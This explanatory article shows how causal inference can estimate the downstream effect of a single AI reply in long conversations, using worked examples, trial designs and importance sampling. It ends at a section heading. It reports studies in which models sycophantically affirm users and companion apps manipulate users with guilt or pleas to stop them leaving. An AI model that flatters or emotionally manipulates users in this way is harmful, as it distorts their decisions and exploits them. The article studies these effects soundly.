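# Estimating the downstream effects of a single AI reply in long conversations

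## What it means for one reply to change a later outcome

The downstream effect of an AI reply is the difference it makes to something that happens later, such as what the user believes when the conversation ends or what they do the following month. These replies come mostly from chatbots and assistants built on language models, and a conversation with one can last for weeks. When a conversation ends badly, or unexpectedly well, people tend to hold a single reply responsible. Determining whether they are right requires causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened had something been different.

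Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) describe the central difficulty in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for epidemiologists: nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed under the same circumstances, so researchers estimate averages over groups instead. Conversations add another difficulty because the user helps write them. Unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's fifth message depends on what the user has said so far. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, worked through the consequences for political science, where researchers increasingly use AI conversations as experimental treatments. Their definitions also apply to AI assistants generally.

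### Where the conversation splits

A turn is one user message and the AI reply that follows it. The history at a turn is everything the model received before it wrote its reply: the earlier messages, the user's latest message, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and any stored memory of past conversations. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to a history. In practice, it is a model with its settings. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different replies.

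The outcome, Y, is whatever one measures after the reply, and its definition must include a time period. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates why with two investigators. One finds that antibiotics cut deaths from plague by 95 per cent, and the other finds that they make no difference. Both are correct, because the first counted deaths within one year and the second within a hundred. Similarly, a reply that only makes someone resign a month earlier can have a large effect on whether they resign within a week and none on whether they resign within a year.

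Now take a user who has been writing for some time about leaving a job and moving abroad. At the ninth turn the assistant could agree that this is the right choice, or it could question the plan. Picture the conversation splitting there. The history h is identical on both branches. On one the assistant sends reply a, on the other reply a′, and from then on the user and the assistant carry on as they naturally would. Write Y(h, a) for the outcome on the first branch and Y(h, a′) for the outcome on the second. The one-turn effect is the average difference between them:

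E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)]

E is the average over the users who reach that history and over the randomness in what follows. If Y is 1 when the user goes through with the decision and 0 otherwise, an effect of 0.10 means that agreement raises the share of users who go through with it by ten percentage points. This average can include users whom the reply pushed the other way, so it does not show whether the reply caused a particular person's decision.

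Holding the history fixed is essential. Fresh and Shin note that comparing the conversations in which a given sentence appears mixes the effect of the sentence with the differences between the conversations.

### Effects that are easy to confuse with it

Fresh and Shin list nine effects that a researcher might mean by "the effect of a conversation", six of which matter most here.

| What changes | Formula | Example |
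|---|---|---|
| The whole system | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)], where π is a policy | Do fewer users quit their jobs if a company deploys a more questioning assistant? |
| The opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does it matter how the assistant greets them? |
| One reply, given the history | E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)] | Does it matter whether the assistant agrees at turn nine? |
| A feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does warmth matter? |
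| Accumulated exposure to a feature | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | Do twenty warm replies do what one does not? |
| The complete conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | Would this user have acted after a different conversation from start to finish? |

The effect of the whole system is the easiest to estimate, since a company can randomly assign users to different assistants and compare the results. It is also the least specific, because it averages over every conversation the system produces. A reply with a large effect will barely change that average if the system rarely writes it.

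Opening messages seem almost as easy when the chatbot speaks first, as in the experiments that Fresh and Shin have in mind. With most assistants, the user speaks first, so the AI's first reply already responds to something about the user, as any later reply does.

When people say that a chat changed someone, they usually mean the complete conversation, which is the hardest of the six to study. Fresh and Shin imagine a researcher who randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down within a few messages, while the troll answers with an insult and it escalates. Comparing rude conversations with civil ones then largely means comparing trolls with therapists, even though the assignment was random. The one-turn effect avoids part of this problem by holding everything up to the split fixed and letting only the rest vary.

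### What happens after the split

That remainder matters a great deal. Let r be the user's next message after the changed reply. Then

E[Y(h, a)] = Σᵣ P(r | h, a) × V(h, a, r)

where the sum runs over all the messages the user might send, P(r | h, a) is the probability of each, and V(h, a, r) is the expected outcome once the user has sent it and the policy carries on. V depends on the policy. Two assistants could send the same agreeing reply, word for word, at turn nine, and if one of them goes on cheering while the other asks at turn ten what the user will live on, the reply will have a larger effect in the first case than in the second. So a one-turn effect is only fully specified once one has said which policy writes the continuation, meaning the part of the conversation that follows the changed reply.

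Part of a reply's effect comes through the user-response path, which covers changes in what the user thinks, says or does next. Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic replies, which flatter or uncritically affirm the user, left people more convinced that they were in the right. These people also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which suggests that a reply can influence users well after the conversation ends.

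The other path is through the model, which processes the conversation history again at every turn, including its own earlier replies. Those replies can shape the next one even if the user's words stay the same. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from real logs. A user asked for code using a data-analysis method called UMAP, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when the earlier reply was in its history, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

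Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. They used one language model to check 729 replies that another, GPT-5.2, wrote in 150 logged conversations. It flagged pollution in 104 of the replies (14.3 per cent) and 59 of the conversations (39.3 per cent). They then replaced the earlier AI replies with irrelevant text of the same length, kept the user's messages, and regenerated the flagged replies. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. Some might have disappeared even if the replies had been regenerated with the original context, and there is little carry-over to detect once the earlier replies are filler. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the length of the conversations alone caused the problem.

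The strength of this path probably varies by model and task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, documents an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when it can see its own past errors. Showing it only the most recent turns helps. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones, but letting the model reason before it answered removed the effect. The task was keeping a running sum, which is very different from giving someone advice about their life.

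The two paths can also reinforce each other. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) took 40 debatable questions, turned each into matched assertions of varying confidence, and gave all 440 versions to three models. Replies were least sycophantic when the user asked a question, more sycophantic when the user made a plain statement, and most sycophantic when the user professed a belief or a conviction, with only a small difference between belief and conviction. Together with Cheng's result, this suggests a loop in which an agreeing reply makes the user surer, the user writes more firmly, and the model agrees more. The two studies measured separate parts of this loop, so it may be weaker over a real conversation than their combined results suggest.

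Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show how to split an action's effect between the agents' later decisions and the state they share. In their simulated example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step ten, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. To split that figure, they first let the clinician's and the AI's later decisions change as they would have after the override, while keeping the override from acting on the patient directly. This gives a 37.4 per cent chance of success. They then let the patient's condition respond as well, which adds the other 44.6 percentage points. The second step builds on the first because two effects each calculated from what actually happened need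 not add up to the total.

In a conversation, the agents would be the user and the model. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' share of the effect among the individual agents using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. But their method needs a causal model of how everyone would have behaved, along with assumptions that observed data cannot confirm. Researchers can write down that causal model for a simulator but not for a person deciding whether to emigrate, so most research on AI replies estimates only the total effect.

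### A thousand users and a drastic decision

A simple comparison can be far wrong. Suppose 1,000 users tell an assistant they are considering a drastic decision. Half sound committed and half sound undecided. The assistant agrees with some and questions others, and a month later a researcher counts how many went ahead.

| | Committed | Undecided | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees | 225 of 450 act (50%) | 50 of 250 act (20%) | 275 of 700 act (39.3%) |
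| Assistant questions | 20 of 50 act (40%) | 25 of 250 act (10%) | 45 of 300 act (15%) |

The raw difference between agreeing and questioning in the right-hand column is 24.3 points, but agreeing makes a difference of only 10 points for committed users and 10 points for undecided users.

The extra 14 points come from who received which reply. Committed users make up 64 per cent of those with whom the assistant agreed and only 17 per cent of those it questioned. They are also 30 points likelier to act than undecided users, whatever the assistant says. Multiply the two gaps and the discrepancy is accounted for:

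24.3 = 10 + 30 × (0.643 − 0.167)

Statisticians call this confounding: something about the user influences both the reply and the outcome.

Real models seem to behave in roughly this way. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 personal decisions to 106 models and found that telling the model "I've settled on" an option raised its rate of agreement by 24 points on average, with an increase in 105 of the 106. (The match with the raw difference above is a coincidence.) But sounding sure does not always raise agreement. Nearly every model agreed less often when users ended a sentence with a confident "right?" than when they ended it with "maybe?". Parikh tested single messages with one-word answers, so the size of the effect in long conversations is unknown.

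The remedy in this case is simple arithmetic. *Causal Inference* works through a heart-transplant trial with the same structure, in which doctors give new hearts to 75 per cent of critical patients and 50 per cent of the rest. The raw figures make transplants look harmful, with a risk of death 1.26 times as high. Within each group of patients they make no difference at all. To get the right overall answer, one calculates the risk within each group and then averages using each group's share of the whole population, a procedure known as standardisation:

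E[Y(a)] = Σₗ E[Y | L = l, A = a] × Pr(L = l)

Here A is the treatment and L is the group. The two groups in the running example are equal in size, so if the assistant had agreed with everybody, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% would have acted. If it had questioned everybody, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% would have acted. The true effect is the difference, 10 percentage points.

Of the 1,000 users, 320 went ahead. Someone who trusted the raw difference would attribute 170 of those decisions to the assistant's agreement (24.3 per cent of 700), but the correct number is 70. The effect of one reply also differs from the effect of a policy. Replacing this assistant with one that always questions users at this turn would lower the share who act from 32 to 25 per cent. The change is 7 points rather than 10 because the present assistant already questions 300 of the users.

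Confounding can also hide a harm or make it look like a benefit. Suppose a more cautious assistant questions 450 of the committed users and agrees with only 50, with everything else as before. Now 75 of the 300 users who heard agreement act (25 per cent), compared with 205 of the 700 who heard questions (29.3 per cent). Agreement appears to make users less likely to act, though it still raises everybody's chance of acting by 10 points. Kenah (2024), in *Rothman diagrams*, discusses an epidemiological example of this pattern, a survey of 1,314 women in Newcastle in which 24 per cent of smokers died within twenty years, compared with 31 per cent of nonsmokers. The smokers were younger, and after standardisation for age the figures become 31 per cent for smokers and 26 per cent for nonsmokers.

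### When data can reveal the effect

Standardisation gave the right answer because the example quietly met three conditions. In real logs each of them can fail.

The replies must be as good as random given the history. Fresh and Shin doubt that this often holds for messages within a conversation. Users differ in traits such as curiosity, hostility or resolve, which shape both the exchange and the outcome, and the record may not capture them fully. This concern is hard to answer when the adviser is human, because a human may notice things that no transcript contains. A language model, however, has access to the user only through its history. If the researcher has that full history, a hidden trait can affect the reply only through text the researcher also has, and the remaining variation in the reply is random. The condition fails when the researcher has less information than the model had,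 for instance because nobody logged the system prompt or the memory, or when a company sends different kinds of users to different models.

In practice, researchers rarely compare full histories. They compare types of history, such as "committed" and "undecided" in the running example, and this brings the problem back. Suppose the assistant had used its 50 challenges only on committed users who mentioned having small children, and such users are less likely to act anyway. Part of the 10-point gap among committed users would then reflect having small children rather than the reply, and averaging over committed and undecided users would not reveal this.

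Each reply being compared must also have had a real chance of occurring after the given history. This condition is called overlap, or positivity in epidemiology. The chance of a reply is its reply probability, which in the example is 0.9 for agreeing with a committed user and 0.5 for agreeing with an undecided one. If the assistant had agreed with all 500 committed users, the data would include no case of questioning one, and any estimate of its effect on them would be a guess based on the undecided users. Igelström and colleagues distinguish gaps like this one, where a combination is impossible, from gaps that arise by chance in a small sample. Long conversations constantly produce the second kind, since hardly any two histories are the same. Using the full history makes the first condition believable but leaves nothing to compare, while using a coarse summary provides comparisons but reintroduces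 confounding. Researchers who know the reply probabilities can avoid this trade-off by using them to compute importance weights, which doesn't require matching one history to another.

Finally, the change must be well defined. "The assistant agrees" covers 700 different texts in the example, some effusive and some grudging. Igelström and colleagues note that when a treatment comes in several versions with different effects, the estimate is an average over them. The 10 points are therefore the average effect of agreement as this assistant tends to express it, and another assistant's agreement might have a larger or smaller effect. Even the same wording can come across differently depending on the conversation before it. In Fresh and Shin's example, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissals.

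Fresh and Shin also require that one user's conversation not affect other users' outcomes. That assumption is usually safe, but less so for a system that keeps learning from its conversations.

### Why wording is hard to take apart

A researcher may care less about two particular replies than about a feature on which they differ, such as whether they agree with the user. Randomising which reply is sent does not by itself isolate the effect of that feature. Suppose a trial randomly sends each user either "That sounds right for you, and I'm here if it gets hard" or "Have you worked out what you would live on?". Randomisation makes the two groups of users comparable, so the difference in outcomes is the effect of sending one text instead of the other. It can't be attributed to agreement alone, because the replies also differ in warmth, in whether they promise support, and in whether they bring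 up money.

Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling. Suppose D is the feature of interest and B is everything else in the message that affects the outcome. Comparing messages with different values of D gives the effect of D alone only if B is independent of D, which is seldom true because both are properties of the same text. Warm replies, for example, tend to agree with the user and may also be longer. The problem also arises with other kinds of text. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue that nearly all causal claims about text depend on some simplified representation of it, and that constructing this representation from data introduces further risks. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) defines the effect of a linguistic feature as what happens when that feature changes and the text's other attributes stay fixed. This is hard to do with actual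 sentences, since making an agreeing reply colder, for instance, can also make it sound reluctant.

A researcher who wants to study agreement itself therefore needs many pairs of replies in which length, warmth and other features vary independently of agreement. Otherwise, the researcher must measure those features and adjust for them, and adjustment can't account for features that weren't measured.

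## Trials that randomise single replies to real users

The most direct way to measure a reply's effect is to choose the reply at random. In the earlier example of users considering a drastic decision, when a user reaches turn nine, the system randomly selects whether the assistant agrees with the plan or questions it, each with probability one half. The system stores the conversation history, the selection and the probability used. The conversation then continues as usual, and a month later the researcher asks all of these users whether they went ahead.

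If a fair coin decided each user's reply, about 250 committed and 250 undecided users would hear agreement, and the same numbers would hear questions. The raw shares who act would then be 35 per cent after agreement and 25 per cent after questions, the same figures that standardisation gave, and the researcher would not need to know who was committed. Random assignment also balances traits that no transcript mentions, such as having small children, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the trial grows.

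This design needs fewer assumptions than any other because replies are assigned at random given the conversation history, and every user could have received either reply (overlap). The researcher still has to define the two replies clearly and measure outcomes for nearly all users. If the users who received an agreeing reply and regretted it are the ones who ignore the follow-up survey, the comparison is biased even when the randomisation is sound.

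### Setting up the coin toss

Fresh and Shin recommend this design to researchers who care about a message rather than a whole chatbot. They add an indicator, Q, which equals 1 at the histories where the researcher intervenes, so that the trial estimates

E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′) | Q = 1]

The result applies directly only to the situations in which the trial randomises replies, so a trial that randomises only when a user mentions resigning gives no direct information about users who mention divorce. It is also hard to learn how the effect differs between kinds of conversation history, because hardly any two histories match. Researchers can still estimate the average effect over all eligible histories without matching them. If the chance of getting each reply is the same for every user, they can compare the average outcomes of the two groups. If that chance depends on the history, they can use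 the recorded probabilities to correct for it.

The coin toss usually selects a type of reply, which the model then writes. The model may not follow the instruction: if told to agree, it might hedge when the user sounds desperate. The researcher should therefore compare users by the type of reply they were assigned, because grouping them by how agreeable the replies turned out would reintroduce confounding. A neater arrangement is to have the model write both replies before the toss, so that someone can check that each is acceptable and of the intended type, and drop the pair if either is not.

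### Many tosses for the same person

Mobile health researchers have run similar trials for about a decade. In a micro-randomised trial, the system randomises each participant repeatedly, often hundreds of times, at moments called decision points. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a typical one. Every day for 60 days, the system picked one of six kinds of therapy-skill text message or no message for each participant, with probability 1/7 for each option. It also picked one of three time slots. Three hours after the message, participants rated their mood from 1 to 9.

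That mood rating is a proximal outcome, one that follows soon after the treatment. The usual analysis estimates the causal excursion effect, the difference that a brief departure from the trial's routine makes to such an outcome. The size of this effect depends on the routine because, as *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains, it averages over the treatments the trial's randomisation delivered beforehand. Designers can therefore use the sign of the effect to tell whether giving the treatment more often in some context would improve on what the trial did.

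The important outcomes of a conversation tend to come much later. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extended the method to a single outcome Y measured at the end of a study. Let D be the trial's policy, the rule that sets the chance of treatment at each decision point. Two other policies copy D everywhere except at decision point t. There, D¹ₜ always treats anyone who is eligible, and D⁰ₜ never treats. The distal causal excursion effect is

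τ(t, s) = E[Y(D¹ₜ) − Y(D⁰ₜ) | Sₜ = s]

where Sₜ is whatever part of the history the researcher wants to separate the results by. It can be empty, which gives one average for everybody. If Sₜ were the full history, τ would be the one-turn effect at that history, with the trial's policy in force for the rest of the conversation. An older family of methods, structural nested mean models, instead compares treatment with no treatment at t while removing all treatment afterwards. For a chatbot, that would be the effect of agreeing at turn nine if the assistant never agreed again, which is seldom what anyone wants to know.

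Eligibility matters because some moments rule treatment out. A phone app should not send notifications to someone who is driving, and a trial about drastic decisions has nothing to randomise in a chat about recipes. Qian shows that when Sₜ is empty,

τ(t) = Pr(eligible at t) × (average effect among those eligible)

If agreement has a 10-point effect on eligible users and only a fifth of users are eligible at turn nine, τ is 2 points. Fresh and Shin's version, which conditions on eligibility, is 10 points. Both are correct, so a reader has to know which one a trial reports.

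A treatment can also change who is eligible for later treatments. One of Qian's examples has two decision points. The first treatment adds β₁ to the outcome and the second adds β₂, but receiving the first lowers a person's chance of being eligible for the second by ρ₁. If eligible people receive the second treatment with probability p, the effect of the first is β₁ − β₂pρ₁. Similarly, a chatbot's blunt question might help in itself but also make some users close the app and miss useful later replies. The distal effect includes that loss, which the usual proximal effect leaves out.

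### Why the effect depends on the other turns

Qian uses another example to show how the effect of one treatment changes with the frequency of the rest. Suppose each treatment adds β to the outcome, but two treatments in a row annoy people and cost α. If the system treats with probability p at every decision point, the effect of a single treatment somewhere in the middle of the study is

τ = β − 2αp

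The factor of 2 is needed because a treatment can clash with both the one before it and the one after it. With β = 10 and α = 4, one treatment has an effect of 9.2 points in a trial that treats a tenth of the time and 2.8 points in a trial that treats nine-tenths of the time. Both figures are correct, and they differ because a treatment in the second trial is more likely to have other treatments next to it.

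Questions from an assistant could plausibly work like this, as the fifth challenge in a row might do little except irritate the user. The effect of agreement might instead grow with repetition, if agreeing replies and firmer messages from users reinforce each other. In either case, a trial that randomises every turn estimates the effect of a reply in conversations unlike the ones people normally have. A trial meant to study the assistant as the company actually runs it should randomise one turn per conversation and leave the others to the usual policy. This gives fewer randomised replies from each user, so the trial has to be larger.

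### HeartSteps

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a trial aimed at getting sedentary adults to move more. It followed 37 people for six weeks, with five decision points a day, or 210 per person. Participants were eligible when they were not driving or already walking and their phone had a stable connection, which was the case about 80 per cent of the time. When they were eligible, the system sent a suggestion to walk or stretch with probability 0.6 and otherwise sent nothing. A wristband counted their steps. Qian used each person's average daily steps in the sixth week as a rough measure of habit and estimated how the suggestions of the first five weeks had affected it.

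| Quantity | Estimate (steps per day in week six) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion, averaged over weeks one to five | 69 | −107 to 245 |
| A suggestion at the very first decision point | 344 | −74 to 761 |
| Change in the effect with each later decision point | −3.4 | −7.5 to 0.7 |

On these figures, earlier suggestions had larger long-term effects than later ones, even though more time separated them from the outcome. The last two rows imply that the effect declines in a straight line, reaching zero after about 100 decision points, near the end of the third week. A more flexible curve rises during the first week, then falls and crosses zero around the end of the second week. Qian proposes that early suggestions build momentum, while later ones reach people who have already formed the habit or have stopped paying attention.

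This hypothesis has weak support, because all three intervals include zero. The estimates also look too large. If the effects of separate suggestions added up, 69 steps for each of 175 decision points, at a 0.6 chance of treatment, would come to more than 7,000 extra steps a day, a remarkable change in sedentary people. HeartSteps is better evidence that the method can run on real data than that early prompts matter more. Qian also points out that the suggestions continued during the sixth week, so the result might have been different if they had stopped.

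### Trials with messages written by language models

HeartSteps randomised whether to send a notification, and a later trial randomised which system wrote the message. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) both report on this later trial, so they count as one piece of evidence. Each day for 28 days, participants answered a few questions about their mood and confidence, wrote a short reflection, and received one motivational message. Five message generators each had a 0.20 chance of producing it. Two used fixed templates, and one of these used a learning algorithm to choose the template based on past ratings. The other three used a language model to personalise the text. One used the model alone, one also gave it the participant's earlier messages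 and ratings, and one had the learning algorithm choose the type of message.

Participants found the language-model messages clearly more helpful than the templates. The version with access to past interactions scored highest, at 3.89 out of 5, but Hofer and colleagues found no significant differences among the three language-model versions. These results cover only ratings given the same day. Song and colleagues reported only small, noisy changes in longer-term motivation. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part and 28 completed the final questionnaire. Even if everyone had completed it, a before-and-after survey could not have shown which generator helped, because everyone received messages from all five. The only usable information comes from chance differences in how many days each person had with each generator, and 54 people are too few for those differences to show much.

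When the language model selected the persuasion technique itself, it mostly used one, whereas the learning algorithm kept trying all four. Comparing the generators therefore doesn't separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the wording.

Same-day ratings can also mislead about later effects. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) gave 25 psychotherapy students simulated patients to practise on for five weeks. After each session the system randomly chose one of four review activities. In one, students compared particular things they had said with an AI's suggestions. They rated this activity 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the plainest one (interval 0.29 to 2.29), but in the next session it led to a small drop in their use of strong questions, one of the skills the course taught.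 Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques. Ratings were available for only 91 of 171 sessions, which could bias the comparison if students were less likely to rate activities they disliked.

### Randomising a chatbot's answer to "goodbye"

A series of experiments on companion apps comes closest to randomising one reply in the middle of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps. Five of the apps sometimes tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty, and did so in 37 per cent of their replies. The researchers then built a companion, Jessie, on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random, and participants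 could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When Jessie replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four replies, including one in which Jessie grabs the user's arm, also increased both figures. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats and found no sign that chat length changed the effect of the "one more thing" reply.

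The trial randomised a single reply after real conversations that differed between participants, and a language model wrote any later replies. It therefore measures the effect of one turn, averaged over participants' conversation histories. The user-response path is also visible. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and every participant they classified in the "one more thing" group had responded with curiosity. Their statistical analyses also attribute much of the effect to curiosity and anger. Those analyses deserve less confidence than the main result, because the trial randomised replies, not feelings, and participants reported their feelings only after they had finished chatting.

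The result may not generalise to ordinary conversations, because the experimenters told people when to say goodbye, and many of them had probably not wanted to leave yet. The replies were also scripted, and the outcome was measured within minutes. Staying is an ambiguous outcome too, since about three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they were going. In a further study, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined using the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised their stated intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 out of 100, while the "one more thing" reply made no detectable difference. A reply that prolongs one conversation may therefore lead people to quit the app sooner, although this study measured stated intentions and not actual departures.

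The exercise trial randomised who wrote a reply, but no conversation followed. The companion experiments included conversations but used scripted replies. No live trial appears to have randomised individual model-written replies within an ongoing conversation and then followed users for weeks. AI companies could easily run one and may have done so without publishing it.

### Trials that randomise a whole chatbot

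Most trials with AI systems assign each person to one chatbot or another for the whole conversation. An example is Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*. Its 915 participants were American adults aged 45 to 75 who had never completed screening for bowel cancer. They either chatted with GPT-4.1, which used a counselling style known as motivational interviewing, or read a single message written by the same model, an expert leaflet, or an unrelated story. Before and after, they rated how likely they were to get screened within a year.

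Compared with the story, the chatbot raised the intention to take a stool test by about 14 points out of 100, the single AI message by about 13 and the leaflet by 7.5. For colonoscopy, neither AI version beat the leaflet. The chatbot and the single message did not differ significantly on either test, even though people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. Conversation may still add something, because Sehgal and colleagues could not rule out a difference of more than 4.3 points on the stool test. The interval ran from 3.05 points in favour of the single message to 4.82 in favour of the chatbot. They measured intentions straight after the reading or the chat, and don't know who got screened.

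The comparison between the AI-written message and the story does concern a single message, but nothing came before or after it. In the chatbot group, the model wrote over 1,200 words per person, and the trial can't show which of them mattered. One reply may have put people off and the next won them back. Looking within the group for the replies that preceded the largest gains would not help, because participants' own answers shaped what the chatbot wrote. A trial of this size also could not detect the effect of a rare reply. If the chatbot sends a reply in 2 per cent of conversations and it moves the outcome by 10 points each time, the group average shifts by only 0.2 points.

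Researchers can narrow down which features of a chatbot matter by building several versions that differ in known ways. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, assigned 543 people to five versions with different combinations of guidance, suggestions and feedback. Feedback on a user's draft goal improved the quality of the goals, and suggestions did not. Neither made people more committed to their goals. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tests tone in the same way, with empathetic, standard and non-empathetic versions of an exercise coach, though its pilot had only 21 participants. These designs can show that a feature helps when it is present throughout a conversation, but not whether a single piece of feedback made the difference for the people who received it.

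### How many users a trial needs

Suppose that a trial sends equal numbers of users reply a and reply a′ and counts how many go on to act. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who act in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

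| Outcome after reply a | Outcome after reply a′ | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | about 325 |
| 30% | 25% | about 1,250 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

A university team could run the trial in the drastic-decision example, but not the one in the last row. The last row resembles the harms people worry about most, such as a suicide attempt following a conversation. Detecting a reply that doubled the risk of such an event would take nearly half a million eligible users. If one conversation in fifty reaches a suitable history, the first row requires 32,500 conversations and the last about 23.5 million.

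Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring an earlier, more common outcome, such as whether users say they have made a plan. This works only if the early measure changes with the later one, and the studies of the psychotherapy students and the companion-app users both give reason to doubt that it always does. Adjusting for what people reported before the reply is safer, as Sehgal and colleagues did with participants' initial intentions. This removes some of the variation unrelated to treatment.

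### Replies that nobody may assign

A trial should assign only replies that would be acceptable to send anyway. No review board should let a researcher randomise whether a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, confirms a paranoid belief or tells a patient to stop taking their medicine. Doctors apply a similar rule to treatments. Randomisation is justified when informed people are unsure which option is better, and participants should not get worse care than they would otherwise receive. Consent does not remove these limits, particularly for a person in crisis. Mild replies can be upsetting too. After the first farewell experiment, some people in a Reddit discussion compared Jessie's answers to former partners, one of whom had threatened suicide.

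One alternative is to randomise extra help. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a trial among people with severe suicidal thoughts who have taken an online self-test. The trial randomises a short message designed to overcome their reluctance to contact the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. An AI company could similarly randomise a reply that points to a helpline more clearly or suggests calling a friend. Such a trial measures how much good the addition does, but not how much damage a bad reply would have done.

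A trial can also withdraw something of doubtful benefit that users already get. The assistant in the running example agrees with 90 per cent of committed users. If nobody knows whether this is harmful, the company could have it question a randomly chosen half of them instead. Neither group would hear more agreement than before, and comparing them would still measure the effect of agreeing rather than questioning. The trial needs a rule for stopping early, because continuing to agree becomes hard to defend once the results suggest that it is harmful.

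Researchers can limit exposure further by assigning the riskier reply to fewer users. To detect a difference between rates of 35 and 25 per cent, a trial that splits users equally needs about 650 people, of whom 325 receive the riskier reply. If only a tenth of users receive it, the trial needs about 1,950 people, but only 195 are exposed. This is sensible when users are plentiful and the suspected harm is moderate. If a reply would be wrong to send even once, researchers have to study conversations in which an assistant has already sent it, or simulations in which no real person reads it.

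## Reweighting logged conversations with importance sampling

Companies that run AI assistants already hold vast numbers of conversations, including some in which the assistant sent a reply that no review board would let a researcher assign. Importance sampling counts some logged conversations more heavily than others, so that the log as a whole resembles what a different policy would have produced. The method costs little and doesn't expose anyone to new replies, but a handful of conversations can receive nearly all the weight.

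### How the weights work

Suppose the log comes from a policy π₀, and a researcher wants the expected outcome if another policy, π, had chosen the reply at turn nine. That is an average over histories and over the replies that π would send:

E_π[Y] = Σₕ P(h) Σₐ π(a | h) × E[Y | h, a]

The researcher has no conversations from π, but can multiply and divide each term by π₀(a | h), the chance that the logging policy sent that reply:

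E_π[Y] = Σₕ P(h) Σₐ π₀(a | h) × [π(a | h) ÷ π₀(a | h)] × E[Y | h, a] = E_π₀[w × Y]

The result is an average over conversations from π₀, which are the ones in the log. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w. A reply that π would send twice as often as π₀ did has weight 2, and a reply that π would never send has weight 0. The estimate is the average, over all users, of each user's outcome multiplied by the weight of the reply that user received.

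In the running example, the assistant agreed with committed users with probability 0.9 and with undecided users with probability 0.5. A policy that always agrees has probability 1 of agreeing, so the weight for a reply that agreed is 1 ÷ 0.9 for committed users and 1 ÷ 0.5 for undecided users. The same calculation gives the weights for a policy that always questions.

| Logged reply | Users | Who acted | Weight | Weighted number who acted |
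|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a committed user | 450 | 225 | 1.11 | 250 |
| Agreed with an undecided user | 250 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Questioned a committed user | 50 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Questioned an undecided user | 250 | 25 | 2 | 50 |

The first two rows add up to 350 of 1,000 users, or 35 per cent, and the last two to 250, or 25 per cent. Standardisation gave the same figures, but we can calculate the weights without grouping similar users, using only the probability of the reply that each user got.

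They cost precision, though. Each of the 20 committed users who acted after a question stands for ten people, and if three more had happened to act, the estimate would have been 28 per cent instead of 25. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) gives as

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of 643 for estimating what happens if the assistant always agrees, and 167 if it always questions. Because the weights average 1 here, the effective sample size equals the number of conversations divided by the average squared weight, which is 1.56 for the first policy and 6 for the second.

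### One changed turn or a whole new policy

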